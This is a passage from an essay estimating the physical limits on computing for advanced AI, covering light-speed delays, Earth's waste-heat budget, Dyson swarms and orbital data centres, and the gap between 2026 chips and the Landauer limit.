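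The faster a mind runs, the smaller its maximum size. For a mind that runs a million times faster than a human one, the maximum is 30 metres. To such a mind, the 42 milliseconds light takes to cross the Earth would feel like 12 hours, and the 1,000 seconds it takes to cross the Earth's orbit would feel like 32 years.

Sandberg suggests that a mind could grow beyond these limits by working in layers, with fast local systems handling most things and slower ones coordinating them. Human brains already do this, since much of perception and movement happens before a person is aware of it. People also still experience themselves as one mind after surgeons have cut the main connection between the halves of their brain. This is fair evidence that a mind with internal delays can feel unified, but weaker evidence that its parts would agree. Two distant parts of a very large machine could learn different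 things and commit to conflicting plans before a message from either reached the other.

Whether to call that one mind is partly a question of definition. A more practical test is whether the parts can reach a joint decision before they have to act. A machine as wide as the Earth's orbit could act as one if it had a year to decide, because its opposite sides would have time for about 16,000 exchanges. With only ten minutes, the two sides would have to decide separately. Rules agreed in advance would make their choices more consistent, but neither side could take account of what the other had just seen.

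The delay most slows long chains of dependent steps that draw on data from all over the machine. A billion such steps would take half a second on a chip at one step per tick, 16 months if each step had to wait for a signal to cross a machine as wide as the Earth, and 32,000 years if the machine were as wide as the Earth's orbit. Keeping the whole calculation in one place avoids the delay but makes no use of the rest of the machine. The delay also limits rapid responses. A local part can respond at once using data it already holds, but requesting and receiving data from the far side of the orbit takes at least 33 minutes.

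Many large tasks lose little speed to this delay. Testing a billion candidate drugs, searching for proofs and running one simulation under many assumptions can all be split into pieces that exchange little data. Even a single weather simulation can spread over a large machine, because each parcel of air directly affects only the air next to it. If neighbouring processors handle neighbouring parcels, most messages travel a short distance.

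## How much computing the Earth can power and cool

For a machine that shares the Earth with living things, energy is a more useful limit on computing than mass. The Earth receives nearly all its energy as sunlight and loses it by radiating infrared into space. A computer turns nearly all the energy it uses into heat, so a big enough computer would noticeably increase the amount of heat the planet has to radiate.

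### The budget in six steps

1. Sunlight at the Earth's distance from the Sun carries about 1,360 watts per square metre. The Earth blocks a disc of 1.28 × 10¹⁴ square metres, so it intercepts about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts.
2. Clouds, ice and bright ground reflect about 30% of this back into space. The Earth absorbs the other 70%, or 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts.
3. Humanity uses about 633 exajoules of energy a year, according to the IEA data that Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, start from. (An exajoule is 10¹⁸ joules.) That is an average of 2 × 10¹³ watts, about 1/8,600 of the intercepted sunlight.
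4. At the Landauer limit and 300 kelvin, all the intercepted sunlight would be enough for 6 × 10³⁷ bit erasures per second.
5. Suppose that fusion or fission reactors power the computers instead, and that their total heat is limited to 1% of the sunlight the Earth absorbs. This allows 1.2 × 10¹⁵ watts, or 2.4 watts for each square metre of the Earth's surface.
6. At the Landauer limit, 1.2 × 10¹⁵ watts is enough for 4 × 10³⁵ erasures per second.

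At 600 erasures per 16-bit FLOP, the last figure is equivalent to 7 × 10³² FLOP/s. Reliable switches that dissipate 100 times the Landauer limit would lower it to 7 × 10³⁰ FLOP/s. With the best possible CMOS efficiency, as estimated by Ho and colleagues and converted from 4 bits to 16, it would be about 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP/s. With the efficiency of 2026 chips, it would be about 10²⁷ FLOP/s.

These FLOP figures assume irreversible logic, but the heat limit applies to any computer, because 1.2 × 10¹⁵ watts warms the planet by the same amount however the computer uses it.

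### Why heat runs out before fuel

Deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen found in seawater, is the best candidate for a nearly unlimited fuel. Nachtrieb and Smith estimate that fusing all the deuterium in the oceans would release 1.6 × 10³¹ joules. At 1.2 × 10¹⁵ watts, that energy would last about 400 million years.

That assumes somebody builds commercial deuterium fusion reactors. All the coal, oil, natural gas and uranium that Nachtrieb and Smith list would last only about 17 years at the same rate. Without fusion, or fission reactors that get far more energy from each tonne of uranium, fuel could run out first.

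If fuel is plentiful, the limit depends on how much heat the planet can get rid of without becoming too warm. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, use a simple energy balance:

S(1 − A)/4 + Q = τσT⁴

The left side is the heat per square metre that the surface has to lose. S is the strength of sunlight, A is the fraction reflected, and Q is the heat from technology. The 4 is there because the Earth's surface has four times the area of the disc that catches the light. On the right, T is the surface temperature, σ is a physical constant, and τ is lower when greenhouse gases trap more heat.

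Because radiation grows with the fourth power of temperature, 1% more heat raises the temperature by only about a quarter of 1%. From today's average of about 288 kelvin, that is 0.7 °C. But the formula leaves out feedbacks, such as warmer air holding more water vapour, which traps more heat. Balbi and Lingam say their formula probably underestimates the warming.

Climate science gives a better estimate. Forster, Storelvmo and colleagues' *The Earth's Energy Budget, Climate Feedbacks, and Climate Sensitivity*, a chapter of the 2021 assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), finds that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air has the same effect as adding about 3.9 watts per square metre. Its best estimate of the eventual warming from that doubling is 3 °C, with a likely range of 2.5 to 4 °C. If a watt of waste heat warms the planet as much as a watt trapped by carbon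 dioxide, 2.4 watts per square metre would eventually add about 1.8 °C to the roughly 1.3 °C that human activity had caused by 2019.

The energy limit in *GATE*, also about 1%, equals 3.1 watts per square metre, which would add about 2.4 °C of warming. A 1% limit is therefore a choice to accept a fairly large amount of warming.

Allowing more warming wouldn't raise the ceiling much. Balbi and Lingam cite research suggesting that a rapid rise of 6 °C could make the world's biodiversity collapse, and that a rise of 12 °C could make large areas uninhabitable for humans. The table uses the IPCC's best estimate for the first four rows and the simple energy balance for the last.

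| Energy for computing | Power (W) | Extra heat (W/m²) | Eventual warming | Erasures per second at the Landauer limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As much as humanity uses now | 2 × 10¹³ | 0.04 | 0.03 °C | 7 × 10³³ |
| New heat equal to 1% of absorbed sunlight | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ | 2.4 | 1.8 °C | 4 × 10³⁵ |
| Enough new heat for 6 °C of warming | 4 × 10¹⁵ | 7.9 | 6 °C | 1.4 × 10³⁶ |
| Enough new heat for 12 °C of warming | 8 × 10¹⁵ | 16 | 12 °C | 2.8 × 10³⁶ |
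| All intercepted sunlight, caught by black panels | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ | 102 | at least 27 °C | 6 × 10³⁷ |

Allowing 12 °C of warming instead of 1.8 °C permits less than seven times as much computing. The increase is probably even smaller, because Forster and colleagues expect each extra watt to cause more warming as the planet gets hotter. The limit for a habitable Earth whose computers run on energy that adds new heat is therefore between 10³⁵ and 10³⁶ erasures per second, and most of the uncertainty in FLOP comes from the computers.

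Waste heat would also have local effects that global averages don't show. If all 1.2 × 10¹⁵ watts came from 1% of the Earth's surface, that area would give off about 240 watts per square metre, as much as the Earth absorbs from the Sun on average. Balbi and Lingam cite climate simulations in which just 1.2 watts per square metre warms the continental United States and western Europe by about half a degree. Computing on this scale would have to spread out its heat or make some regions very hot.

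### Sunlight that would have become heat anyway

Burning coal or fusing deuterium releases energy that would otherwise have stayed in the fuel, so all of it adds to the Earth's heat. Solar power doesn't have to add any, because sunlight that falls on dark ground becomes heat anyway. If a solar panel catches that light first, some of the energy passes through a computer before becoming heat.

For this reason, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, call solar- and wind-powered computing "thermodynamically safe". That description is too strong for solar power, because panels warm the planet by absorbing light that the ground would have reflected into space.

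Balbi and Lingam calculate the effect. If a panel reflects a fraction Aₛ of the light and the surface it covers reflected a fraction A, the extra heat for each watt of absorbed light is:

(A − Aₛ)/(1 − Aₛ)

For a perfectly black panel and the Earth's average reflectivity of 0.3, this is 0.3 watts. The formula assumes the panel turns all the light it absorbs into useful power. *Macroeconomic dynamics in a finite world based on thermodynamic potential* puts the efficiency of real panels at about 20% and the limit for any solar device at about 70%.

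A solar panel that reflects 10% of the light absorbs 90%. If the ground it covers absorbed 70%, the panel adds heat equal to 20% of the light. At 20% efficiency, that is about one watt of extra heat for every watt of electricity. At 70% efficiency, it would be only about 0.3 watts. A power station that turns a third of its heat into electricity adds three watts of heat for every watt of electricity.

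A solar panel adds more heat in a desert than over forest or ocean, because the pale sand it covers would have reflected much more light. Balbi and Lingam also note that large solar farms can warm or cool the surrounding region, and that the effects of building far more of them are very uncertain.

Supplying 1.2 × 10¹⁵ watts from solar panels would also take a lot of land. The sunlight reaching the top of the atmosphere averages 340 watts per square metre over day and night and the whole globe. Panels that turned 20% of this into electricity would need to cover 18 million square kilometres, an area slightly larger than Russia. They would need even more in practice, because air and clouds block part of the light. Plants can't grow under opaque panels without another source of light, and the animals that depend on those plants would lose their food and habitat.

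Covering the whole planet with perfect black panels would provide the full 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts. It would also leave no sunlight for plants and, in Balbi and Lingam's model, warm the Earth by 27 °C even without feedbacks. The ceiling of 6 × 10³⁷ erasures per second therefore applies to a planet used only for computing, and a system meant to protect life on Earth couldn't reach it.

### Making room for more heat

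The Earth can take more waste heat if it absorbs less sunlight or traps less heat. Forster and colleagues estimate that by 2019, human activity since 1750 had the same warming effect as adding 2.72 watts of heat per square metre, mostly because of greenhouse gases. Reversing that effect would allow about 1.4 × 10¹⁵ watts of waste heat, slightly more than the 1% budget, with no net warming compared with 1750.

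Balbi and Lingam mention blocking sunlight with reflective particles in the atmosphere or sunshades in space. Blocking 1% of it would offset the average warming from 1.2 × 10¹⁵ watts of new heat. Blocking all of it would in principle allow a hundred times as much heat, but the Earth would be dark and would need the computers' heat to keep it from freezing.

Abbot and Malani (2025), in *Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth*, dismiss blocking sunlight as a solution because exponential growth would soon use up the extra room for waste heat. They are right if energy use keeps growing. At 15% growth a year, blocking all sunlight would delay the boiling of the oceans by less than two years. But a civilisation that capped its waste heat could benefit greatly from blocking some of the sunlight.

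Moving the computers into space would keep their heat away from the Earth altogether, so the planetary budget limits only computing done on Earth.

### How fast growth could use up the budget

In April 2026, Nachtrieb, of the MIT Sloan School of Management, and Smith, of the rocket company Blue Origin, calculated how soon energy use would reach various limits if it grew at a constant rate. They assume that AI's electricity demand will drive the growth. They describe solar power in space as the obvious next step, which could benefit Smith's employer.

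If energy use starts at D₀ and grows at a rate r, it reaches D₀e^(rt) after a time t. Setting this equal to a limit L and solving for the time gives:

t = k/r, where k = ln(L/D₀)

The Kelvin limit is the amount of waste heat that would bring the Earth's surface to 373 kelvin, the boiling point of water. It is about 22,000 times humanity's present energy use, so k, the natural logarithm of that ratio, is about 10. If energy use grew 1% a year, it would reach the limit in about 1,000 years. At 15% a year, the reported rate of recent growth in AI's electricity demand, it would take about 67 years.

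The time until computing reaches the limit depends on the logarithm of the limit, so the growth rate matters much more than the limit's size. Halving the growth rate doubles the time, whereas a limit 100 times as high adds only 31 years at 15% growth. For the same reason, errors in the climate physics hardly change the estimate. Nachtrieb and Smith's equations start from 255 kelvin, the temperature the Earth would have without a greenhouse effect. Using the actual 288 kelvin shortens the estimate from 67 years to 62.

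A bigger mistake in the 67-year calculation is that it applies AI's growth rate to all 633 exajoules of human energy use, including cars, steelworks and home heating. AI used only about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, by Nachtrieb and Smith's own figures. Their computer simulation avoids this mistake by letting AI's energy use grow at 15% and all other energy use at 2%.

Data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours (1.5 exajoules) in 2024, or 1/424 of humanity's energy use. Growing at 15% a year, they would take about 40 years to match that total. Starting from data centres alone therefore extends the time until boiling from 67 years to about 107. Including the power stations' waste heat, for a total of three joules of heat per joule of electricity, would shorten it by about seven years.

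On the other hand, people would be in serious trouble long before the oceans boiled. Abbot and Malani point to the runaway greenhouse, in which warming puts more water vapour into the air and the vapour causes more warming, until the planet is uninhabitable. In the climate models they cite, this takes between 10% and a little over 21% more sunlight. Treating waste heat as extra sunlight gives these times at 15% growth:

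| Limit | Starting from all human energy use | Starting from data centres alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% of absorbed sunlight, about 1.8 °C of extra warming | 27 years | 68 years |
| Runaway greenhouse | 43–48 years | 83–88 years |
| Boiling, by Nachtrieb and Smith's formula | 67 years | 107 years |

With both corrections, the date at which AI's heat alone becomes a serious climate problem is almost the same as the original date for boiling. But this still assumes 15% growth for nearly seven decades, which would multiply the electricity use of data centres by about 26,000. Nachtrieb and Smith list several things that could slow this growth, including the price of electricity, more efficient hardware and a shortage of human-written text to train on. The 67-year figure follows from the assumed growth rate and is a poor forecast.

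Zhu and Zhu (2026) claim in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II* that heat from human activity will breach critical ecological thresholds much sooner, in less than 6.5 years, even if the Earth's energy imbalance stays constant. The imbalance is the difference between the energy the planet absorbs and the energy it radiates. *The Structural Case for the Eco-Civilization Paradigm* (2026) puts the heat that people release directly at 1/36 of the imbalance, and greenhouse gases cause most of the rest. On that figure, the 485 terawatt-hours that data centres used in 2025 equal about 1/12,000 of the imbalance. Heat from AI chips will therefore contribute almost nothing to any breach in the next 6.5 years, and the carbon dioxide from the power stations that supply the chips matters more.

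### Does growth have to use more energy?

The physicist Thomas Murphy, in *Limits to economic growth* (2022), made a similar calculation without considering AI. Energy use has grown by about 2.3% a year, or tenfold per century. If that continued, the Earth would reach the boiling point of water in just over 400 years. Balbi and Lingam find that even 1% annual growth would make an Earth-like planet uninhabitable within about 1,000 years of the start of its industrial growth.

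Murphy calls his extrapolation an illustration of absurdity and doesn't expect it to come true. He thinks energy growth will end for other reasons, possibly within decades, and that economic growth will have to end soon afterwards. He argues that food, energy and materials can't become an ever smaller share of the economy. If they did, they would become almost free, and someone could buy up the whole supply and raise the price.

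Abbot and Malani disagree about how closely economic growth and energy use are tied together. They split the growth in energy use into three parts:

energy growth = population growth + growth in income per person − growth in income per unit of energy

Between 1965 and 2020, population grew by about 1.5% a year and income per person by 1.7%, while the energy used per unit of income fell by 1.2%, so energy use grew by about 2% a year. If population growth stopped and the other two rates stayed the same, energy use would grow by only 0.53% a year and the Earth would stay habitable for another 1,500 to 2,000 years. If income per person also grew by no more than 1.2% a year, energy use wouldn't grow. In a more detailed economic model, waste heat stops growth within a few hundred years or never does, depending on assumptions that nobody can determine precisely.

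*Waste-heat and economic growth in the very long run* presents a less optimistic economic model that also includes damage from waste heat. In that model, growth lasts only if people do something about the heat.

For AI, the equivalent of income per unit of energy is useful work per joule, which depends on both chips and software. Murphy points out that efficiency gains run out. Electric motors are already 80–90% efficient, and LED lamps are within a factor of three of the theoretical limit. Chips have much more room to improve. Within the 1% heat budget, bringing them from their 2026 efficiency to within a factor of 100 of the Landauer limit would allow about 7,000 times as much computing with no extra warming. Better software could do more useful work with each FLOP, and nobody has found a physical limit on the value of a computation. A superintelligence confined to the Earth could therefore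 keep improving long after its energy use stopped growing.

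## How much computing a star can power

The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, and the Earth intercepts only one part in 2.2 billion of that. A superintelligence that had used up the Earth's heat budget could put its computers in space and collect the rest. The limit on its computing would then depend on how much heat the computers could radiate, and at what temperature.

### From Dyson to the Matrioshka brain

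In 1960 the physicist Freeman Dyson suggested that an expanding civilisation might eventually surround its star with an artificial biosphere. He wanted astronomers to look for its infrared light, because all the energy it captured would have to leave again in that form. *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* (Wright 2023) credits the name "Dyson sphere" to the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev, who in 1964 ranked civilisations by energy use. A Type I civilisation uses the energy available on its planet, Type II the whole output of its star, and Type III that of its galaxy.

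Kardashev calculated that humanity would reach Type II in 3,200 years if its energy use grew by 1% a year. The formula that Nachtrieb and Smith use gives about 200 years for growth of 15% a year from today's level, though nothing suggests that such growth could last that long.

A rigid shell around a star would be unstable, so the usual proposal is a Dyson swarm, a cloud of collectors each in its own orbit.

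Robert Bradbury applied the idea to computing with his Matrioshka brain, which he proposed in 1997 and described at length in 1999. It is a computer made of shells nested like Russian dolls. The innermost shell runs on sunlight, and each shell outside it runs on the waste heat of the one before, until that heat is too cool to use.

### The budget at different temperatures

A machine around the Sun can't store the energy it collects for long without tearing itself apart, so it has to radiate heat as fast as it takes in light. A black surface at temperature T radiates σT⁴ watts per square metre, where σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. If L is the Sun's output, a spherical machine needs a radius R of:

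R = √(L/4πσT⁴)

At the Landauer limit, it can then erase L/(kT ln 2) bits per second. The table gives radii in astronomical units (1 AU is the distance from the Earth to the Sun).

| Temperature | Radius (astronomical units) | Erasures per second | Time for light to cross |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 K | 0.15 | 4 × 10⁴⁶ | 2.6 minutes |
| 300 K | 1.7 | 1.3 × 10⁴⁷ | 29 minutes |
| 100 K | 15 | 4 × 10⁴⁷ | 4.3 hours |
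| 30 K | 172 | 1.3 × 10⁴⁸ | 2 days |
| 6 K | 4,300 | 7 × 10⁴⁸ | 50 days |

Cooling the machine from 300 to 30 kelvin cuts the energy needed for each erasure to a tenth. But each square metre then radiates a ten-thousandth as much heat, so the machine needs 10,000 times the area and 100 times the radius. It would reach almost six times as far out as Neptune. Signals would take longer to cross it, which matters a great deal unless the work splits into independent pieces.

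The 300 K figure is about 3 × 10¹¹ times the rate the Earth could sustain within a heat budget of 1% of absorbed sunlight. At 600 erasures per 16-bit FLOP, it corresponds to 2 × 10⁴⁴ FLOP/s, or 2 × 10⁴² with switches that dissipate 100 times the Landauer limit. Chips as efficient as those of 2026 would reach about 4 × 10³⁸ FLOP/s on the same solar output. All these figures assume irreversible logic.

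### Wright's analysis

Jason Wright, an astronomer at Pennsylvania State University, tracks entropy as well as energy. Sunlight leaves the Sun at about 5,800 kelvin and carries little entropy per joule. The same energy leaves the machine at a lower temperature and carries more. The difference is the room available for erased bits. With Tₛ for the temperature of the Sun's surface, Wright gets:

erasures per second = (4/3) × (L/k ln 2) × (1/T − 1/Tₛ)

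At 300 kelvin this is 1.7 × 10⁴⁷, slightly more than in the table. The figure is higher because thermal radiation carries a third more entropy than the same amount of heat flowing into a body at the same temperature, though the entropy that arrives with the sunlight lowers it by about 5%. The formula also assumes ideal optical circulators, devices that steer light differently depending on its direction, to keep the machine's heat from returning to the Sun. Wright, like Dyson, asks only what physics permits, and these refinements don't matter for an estimate to the nearest order of magnitude.

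His result on nested shells matters more. Suppose an inner shell at 1,000 kelvin passes its heat to an outer one at 300. Leaving out the common factor, the two shells together make:

(1/1,000 − 1/5,800) + (1/300 − 1/1,000) = 1/300 − 1/5,800

With ideal engines, the inner shell makes about 4 × 10⁴⁶ erasures per second and the outer one 1.2 × 10⁴⁷. Together they make exactly as many as the outer shell would alone, because the inner shell's temperature cancels out of the total. With less than ideal engines, nesting reduces the total. Under a common formula for engines that run at maximum power, the pair makes about 19% fewer erasures than the single shell. Wright concludes that Matrioshka brains are not the best way to compute at the Landauer limit.

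Bradbury's design does make sense for computers that use a fixed amount of energy per operation, far above the Landauer limit. Cooling them doesn't reduce that amount, and the same energy can do useful work again at each shell on its way out. Wright calculates that five shells at 1,000, 300, 100, 30 and 10 kelvin could extract work equal to 3.56 times the Sun's output. An infinite number of shells over that range would raise this only to 5.4 times. Adding just the 1,000 K shell to a machine at 300 K would increase the work by about 60% and the radiating area by less than 1%. Every computer in use today uses far more energy than the Landauer limit, so the case against nesting applies only to machines far more efficient than any that exist.

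The best temperature depends on how much material is available. With unlimited material, colder is always better, but the gains are small because the number of erasures grows only as the fourth root of the mass, so doubling the mass adds 19%. Scarce material does the most computing when it is hot, as close to the star as it can survive, because the erasures that a square metre of radiator can support grow as T³. A square metre supports 37 times as many erasures at 1,000 kelvin as at 300.

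Real collectors would sometimes block each other's light. Wright finds that even in a swarm designed to use its mass well, collectors would overlap so much that a ray of starlight would meet a few of them on average if none absorbed it.

This affects what astronomers should look for. Wright expects waste heat in the near or middle infrared, or even visible light. Scharf and Witkowski (2023), in *Rebuilding the Habitable Zone From the Bottom Up with Computational Zones*, suggest that nested structures would appear as cool sources in the far infrared. Wright's argument seems the better guide if mass is hard to obtain, as it probably is.

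### Older estimates

In 1999, Sandberg put the best temperature for a Dyson shell at 6 kelvin, twice that of the cosmic background radiation, the glow left over from the early universe. He gave the shell's capacity as 1.2 × 10⁵⁰ erasures per second, but his formulas give about 3.5 × 10⁴⁸, so the published number seems to be a mistake.

The optimum is also doubtful. Sandberg calculates the machine's efficiency from the temperature difference between the shell and space, but the energy for computing comes from the difference between the Sun and the shell. With that correction, the erasure rate keeps rising towards a limit as the machine cools to the background temperature, so there is no best temperature above it. Releasing heat at 3 K would allow about 1.3 × 10⁴⁹ erasures per second, a hundred times the figure for 300 K.

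The philosopher Nick Bostrom used a much lower estimate in 2003, when he argued that people might be living in a simulation. His rough figure was 10⁴² operations per second for a computer with the mass of a planet. He based it on mass and on designs for molecular machinery, without accounting for power supply or cooling. If each operation erased a bit, a machine the size of the Earth would have to be at about 6,900 kelvin to radiate away the heat, which is hotter than the surface of the Sun. One the size of Jupiter would need to be at about 1,400 kelvin. So 10⁴² is reasonable only for a mostly reversible computer or for one with radiators much larger than a planet.

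At 300 kelvin, 10⁴² erasures per second would take less than a hundred-thousandth of the Sun's output. The two estimates don't conflict, because Bostrom estimated what one planet's worth of hardware could do, while the stellar budget is the amount of computing that one star's energy could power.

### Material, energy and time

Wright estimates that a shell one centimetre thick at the Earth's distance from the Sun would take roughly the mass of the Earth, but the collectors could be thinner. Mercury's mass, spread over the area needed at 300 kelvin, would come to 0.4 kilograms per square metre.

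Present satellites are heavier than that. Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design*, list SpaceX's Starlink v2 mini at 575 kilograms, with about 105 square metres of solar panel, or 5.5 kilograms per square metre. A machine built to that standard would need:

- half the mass of the Moon at 1,000 kelvin
- three-quarters of the mass of the Earth at 300 kelvin
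- 24 times the mass of Jupiter at 30 kelvin, or about 17 times the mass of all the planets together

The lower temperatures in the table are therefore achievable only with extremely thin collectors. Even then, building material would be limited, because most of the planets' mass is hydrogen and helium, which are poorly suited to construction.

Taking a planet apart requires enough energy to lift all of it out of its own gravity. For a uniform sphere of mass M and radius R, this energy is 3GM²/5R. Mercury would take 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules, which the Sun gives off in 78 minutes. The Earth would take about a week of the Sun's output and Jupiter about 170 years. A finished swarm could easily supply this energy, but the builders wouldn't have one when they began.

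The usual plan is therefore to grow the swarm exponentially, with each collector powering the production of more. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, rely on a 2013 paper in which Armstrong and Sandberg argued that the resources of one solar system could send probes to much of the visible universe. They see essentially no limit to the amount of solid matter in solar systems that a civilisation could use, provided it has machinery that can copy itself.

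The build time then depends almost entirely on how fast the machinery copies itself. Going from one square kilometre of collectors to a complete sphere at Mercury's distance takes 55 doublings. That would take 55 years if the area doubled every year, under five years if it doubled every month, and 550 years if it doubled every decade.

The available energy would allow the number of collectors to double very quickly. Sunlight near Mercury is about 9,100 watts per square metre, and lifting a kilogram off the planet takes about 9 million joules. A collector that weighed a kilogram per square metre and used 1% of its light for launches could lift its own mass off the planet in a little over a day. Mining, refining and manufacturing would be much slower. Nobody has built a factory that can make a copy of itself from raw rock, so any estimate of a short build time depends on a guess about the doubling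 time.

Heat is another problem. Taking Mercury apart in 50 years would need an average of 1.1 × 10²¹ watts. If a tenth of that turned into heat on the ground, the surface would reach about 2,300 kelvin, hot enough to melt rock. The launched rock could carry the heat away if it left about 500 degrees hotter than it started, but the mining machines would have to survive those conditions. Building a swarm within decades would break no law of physics, but the estimates are too rough to base plans on.

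### The first steps in orbit

Satellites already run AI for tasks such as detecting clouds and planning what to do next, according to *AI Infrastructure in Space* (2026). Several companies now want to put data centres in orbit.

On 30 January 2026, SpaceX asked the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) for permission to operate up to a million satellites as an orbital data centre. The FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026) quotes the company's description of the system as the "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization". Broadband Breakfast's *SpaceX Seeks FCC Approval For One Million Satellites in Space* (2026) cites a count of 16,910 satellites now in orbit, so a million more would multiply the total by about 60. SpaceX's reply to objectors, *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026),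 bases its case on abundant sunlight and cooling by radiation.

A million satellites with the power of a Starlink v2 mini, about 28 kilowatts each, would have about 28 gigawatts in total. That is half the average consumption of all the world's data centres in 2025, but only one part in 10¹⁶ of the Sun's output. Reaching the Sun's full output (Type II) would take more than 50 further doublings.

Google's study, Project Suncatcher, is more detailed. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues describe 81 satellites flying within a kilometre of a central point, 650 kilometres up, in an orbit that follows the line between day and night. Panels there get nearly constant sunshine and up to eight times as much solar energy per year as panels on the ground at middle latitudes. The satellites fly close together because they exchange data by laser, and the received power falls with the square of the distance. In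 a bench test, one link carried 800 gigabits per second each way, while the design calls for about 10,000 gigabits per second.

The team also put one of Google's AI chips in a proton beam. Its memory began to show irregularities at almost three times the radiation dose expected over five years, and the chip did not fail permanently even at 20 times the expected dose. Radiation would silently corrupt about one result in three million, which is probably acceptable for running a model, but it is not yet known whether it is acceptable for training one.

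The study leaves cooling for later work, but the required area is easy to calculate. A black radiator at 300 kelvin gives off 459 watts per square metre, so each megawatt of chips needs about 2,200 square metres of radiating surface, or a panel of 1,100 square metres that radiates from both sides. At 350 kelvin the panel could be about half as large. A panel facing the Earth would have to be larger, because at that height the planet's infrared glow would add up to about 200 watts per square metre on that side.

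The solar panels need more room than the radiators. With the efficiency and packing that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues assume for Starlink, generating a megawatt takes about 3,700 square metres of panel. To match the power capacity of the largest AI site of 2026, an orbital data centre would need almost four square kilometres of solar panels and a little over one of radiators. Heat can radiate away in a vacuum, but the radiators and the pipes that feed them all have to be launched.

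*Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) proposes saving mass by building a single long satellite with the chips mounted on the panels that power and cool them. Neighbouring modules are half a metre apart, so copper cables can replace the lasers used in Google's design. *Space AI Infrastructure* (2026) proposes tight formations of satellites for heavy computing and scattered satellites closer to the users.

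Launch prices will probably decide whether any of this happens soon. At the current price of about $3,600 a kilogram, launching Starlink-type satellites costs about $14,700 per kilowatt of power for each year of service. At $200 a kilogram it would cost about $810, which is within the $570 to $3,000 that American data centres pay for a kilowatt-year of electricity. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues think launch could reach $200 a kilogram by about 2035 if SpaceX keeps cutting prices at its past rate, which would take around 180 Starship launches a year. Their comparison leaves out the cost of building the satellites. Failed chips would also be hard to replace in orbit.

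### Waiting for a colder universe

The Landauer limit is lower at lower temperatures, and the universe is cooling as it expands. Sandberg and colleagues conclude that a civilisation that wants to do as much computing as possible in total should save its energy and sleep until the universe is colder, and they offer this as a reason why astronomers see no aliens. The background radiation is now at about 3 kelvin. In about 1.4 trillion years it will reach a floor of 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin, so a joule saved until then could erase up to 10³⁰ times as many bits. On that reckoning, the mass-energy of the Earth would eventually power more computing than the mass-energy of the whole observable universe would today.

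They don't expect anyone to get the full factor. Near the final temperature, a civilisation the size of a galaxy supercluster would need 10¹⁷ years to radiate away the entropy of one erased bit. They consider 10⁻⁸ kelvin more realistic, which reduces the gain to about 3 × 10⁸.

Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, reply that the argument rests on confusing energy with the resource that erasure uses up. An erased bit has to pass its entropy to something else, which can be anything that hasn't reached its maximum entropy. For example, an ideal engine running between one kilogram of water at 360 kelvin and another at 280 kelvin could drive the erasure of about 7 × 10²⁴ bits before both were at the same temperature. The temperature of outer space doesn't affect this number, so there is nothing to gain by waiting.

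Sandberg and colleagues had in effect assumed a store of energy that can do work but can't absorb any entropy, so the entropy can only go into the background radiation. But the real universe is full of matter far from equilibrium. Bennett and colleagues find that waiting helps a civilisation only after it has gained control of all the matter it can reach and used up every temperature difference within that matter.

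At that point the original argument holds. If everything a civilisation owned were at 300 kelvin, it could erase about ten times as many bits by waiting for the background to cool from 3 kelvin to 0.3. It would gain almost nothing by using each small drop in temperature as it came. Bennett and colleagues point out that even then, the civilisation could put off the wait by enclosing some of the background radiation in a box and using that as a new place to put entropy.

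The reply is convincing on the physics, and Sandberg confirmed that it summarised his argument fairly. It also shows that a Dyson swarm is wasteful for anyone who cares about total computation over trillions of years, because the swarm radiates its heat into space, where nobody can recover the entropy.

For a machine that must produce answers soon, the rate of computation matters more than the total, and waiting does not increase the rate. In one example from Sandberg and colleagues, a civilisation the size of a supercluster runs on one watt at 2.8 × 10⁻¹¹ kelvin and makes 3.8 × 10³³ erasures per second. The Earth could make about 100 times as many per second today within its 1% heat budget.

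## How far today's AI is from the ceilings

When energy is the scarce resource, computing's headroom is the possible gain in efficiency multiplied by the possible increase in power use.

### Efficiency times power

At the Landauer limit and 300 kelvin, one joule is enough for about 3.5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP at 64 bits or 6 × 10¹⁷ at 16 bits. The AI chips and sites of 2026 perform about 10¹² FLOP per joule at 16 bits, so the 16-bit limit is about 6 × 10⁵ times higher, or 5.8 orders of magnitude. Comparing a 16-bit chip with the 64-bit limit, an easy mistake, gives a gap of only 4.5 orders of magnitude.

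The world's data centres used an average of 5.5 × 10¹⁰ watts in 2025. The Earth's heat budget of 1% of absorbed sunlight is 4.3 orders of magnitude higher, and the Sun's output is 15.8 orders higher. Orders of magnitude add when the factors multiply, which gives these totals:

| Efficiency ceiling | FLOP per joule at 16 bits | Orders of magnitude in efficiency | Total within the Earth's heat budget | Total with the Sun's output |
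| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best possible CMOS (Ho and colleagues) | 2.9 × 10¹⁴ | 2.5 ± 0.7 | 6.8 | 18.3 |
| Switches that dissipate 100 times the Landauer limit | 6 × 10¹⁵ | 3.8 ± 1 | 8.1 | 19.6 |
| Landauer limit at 300 K | 6 × 10¹⁷ | 5.8 ± 1 | 10.1 | 21.6 |

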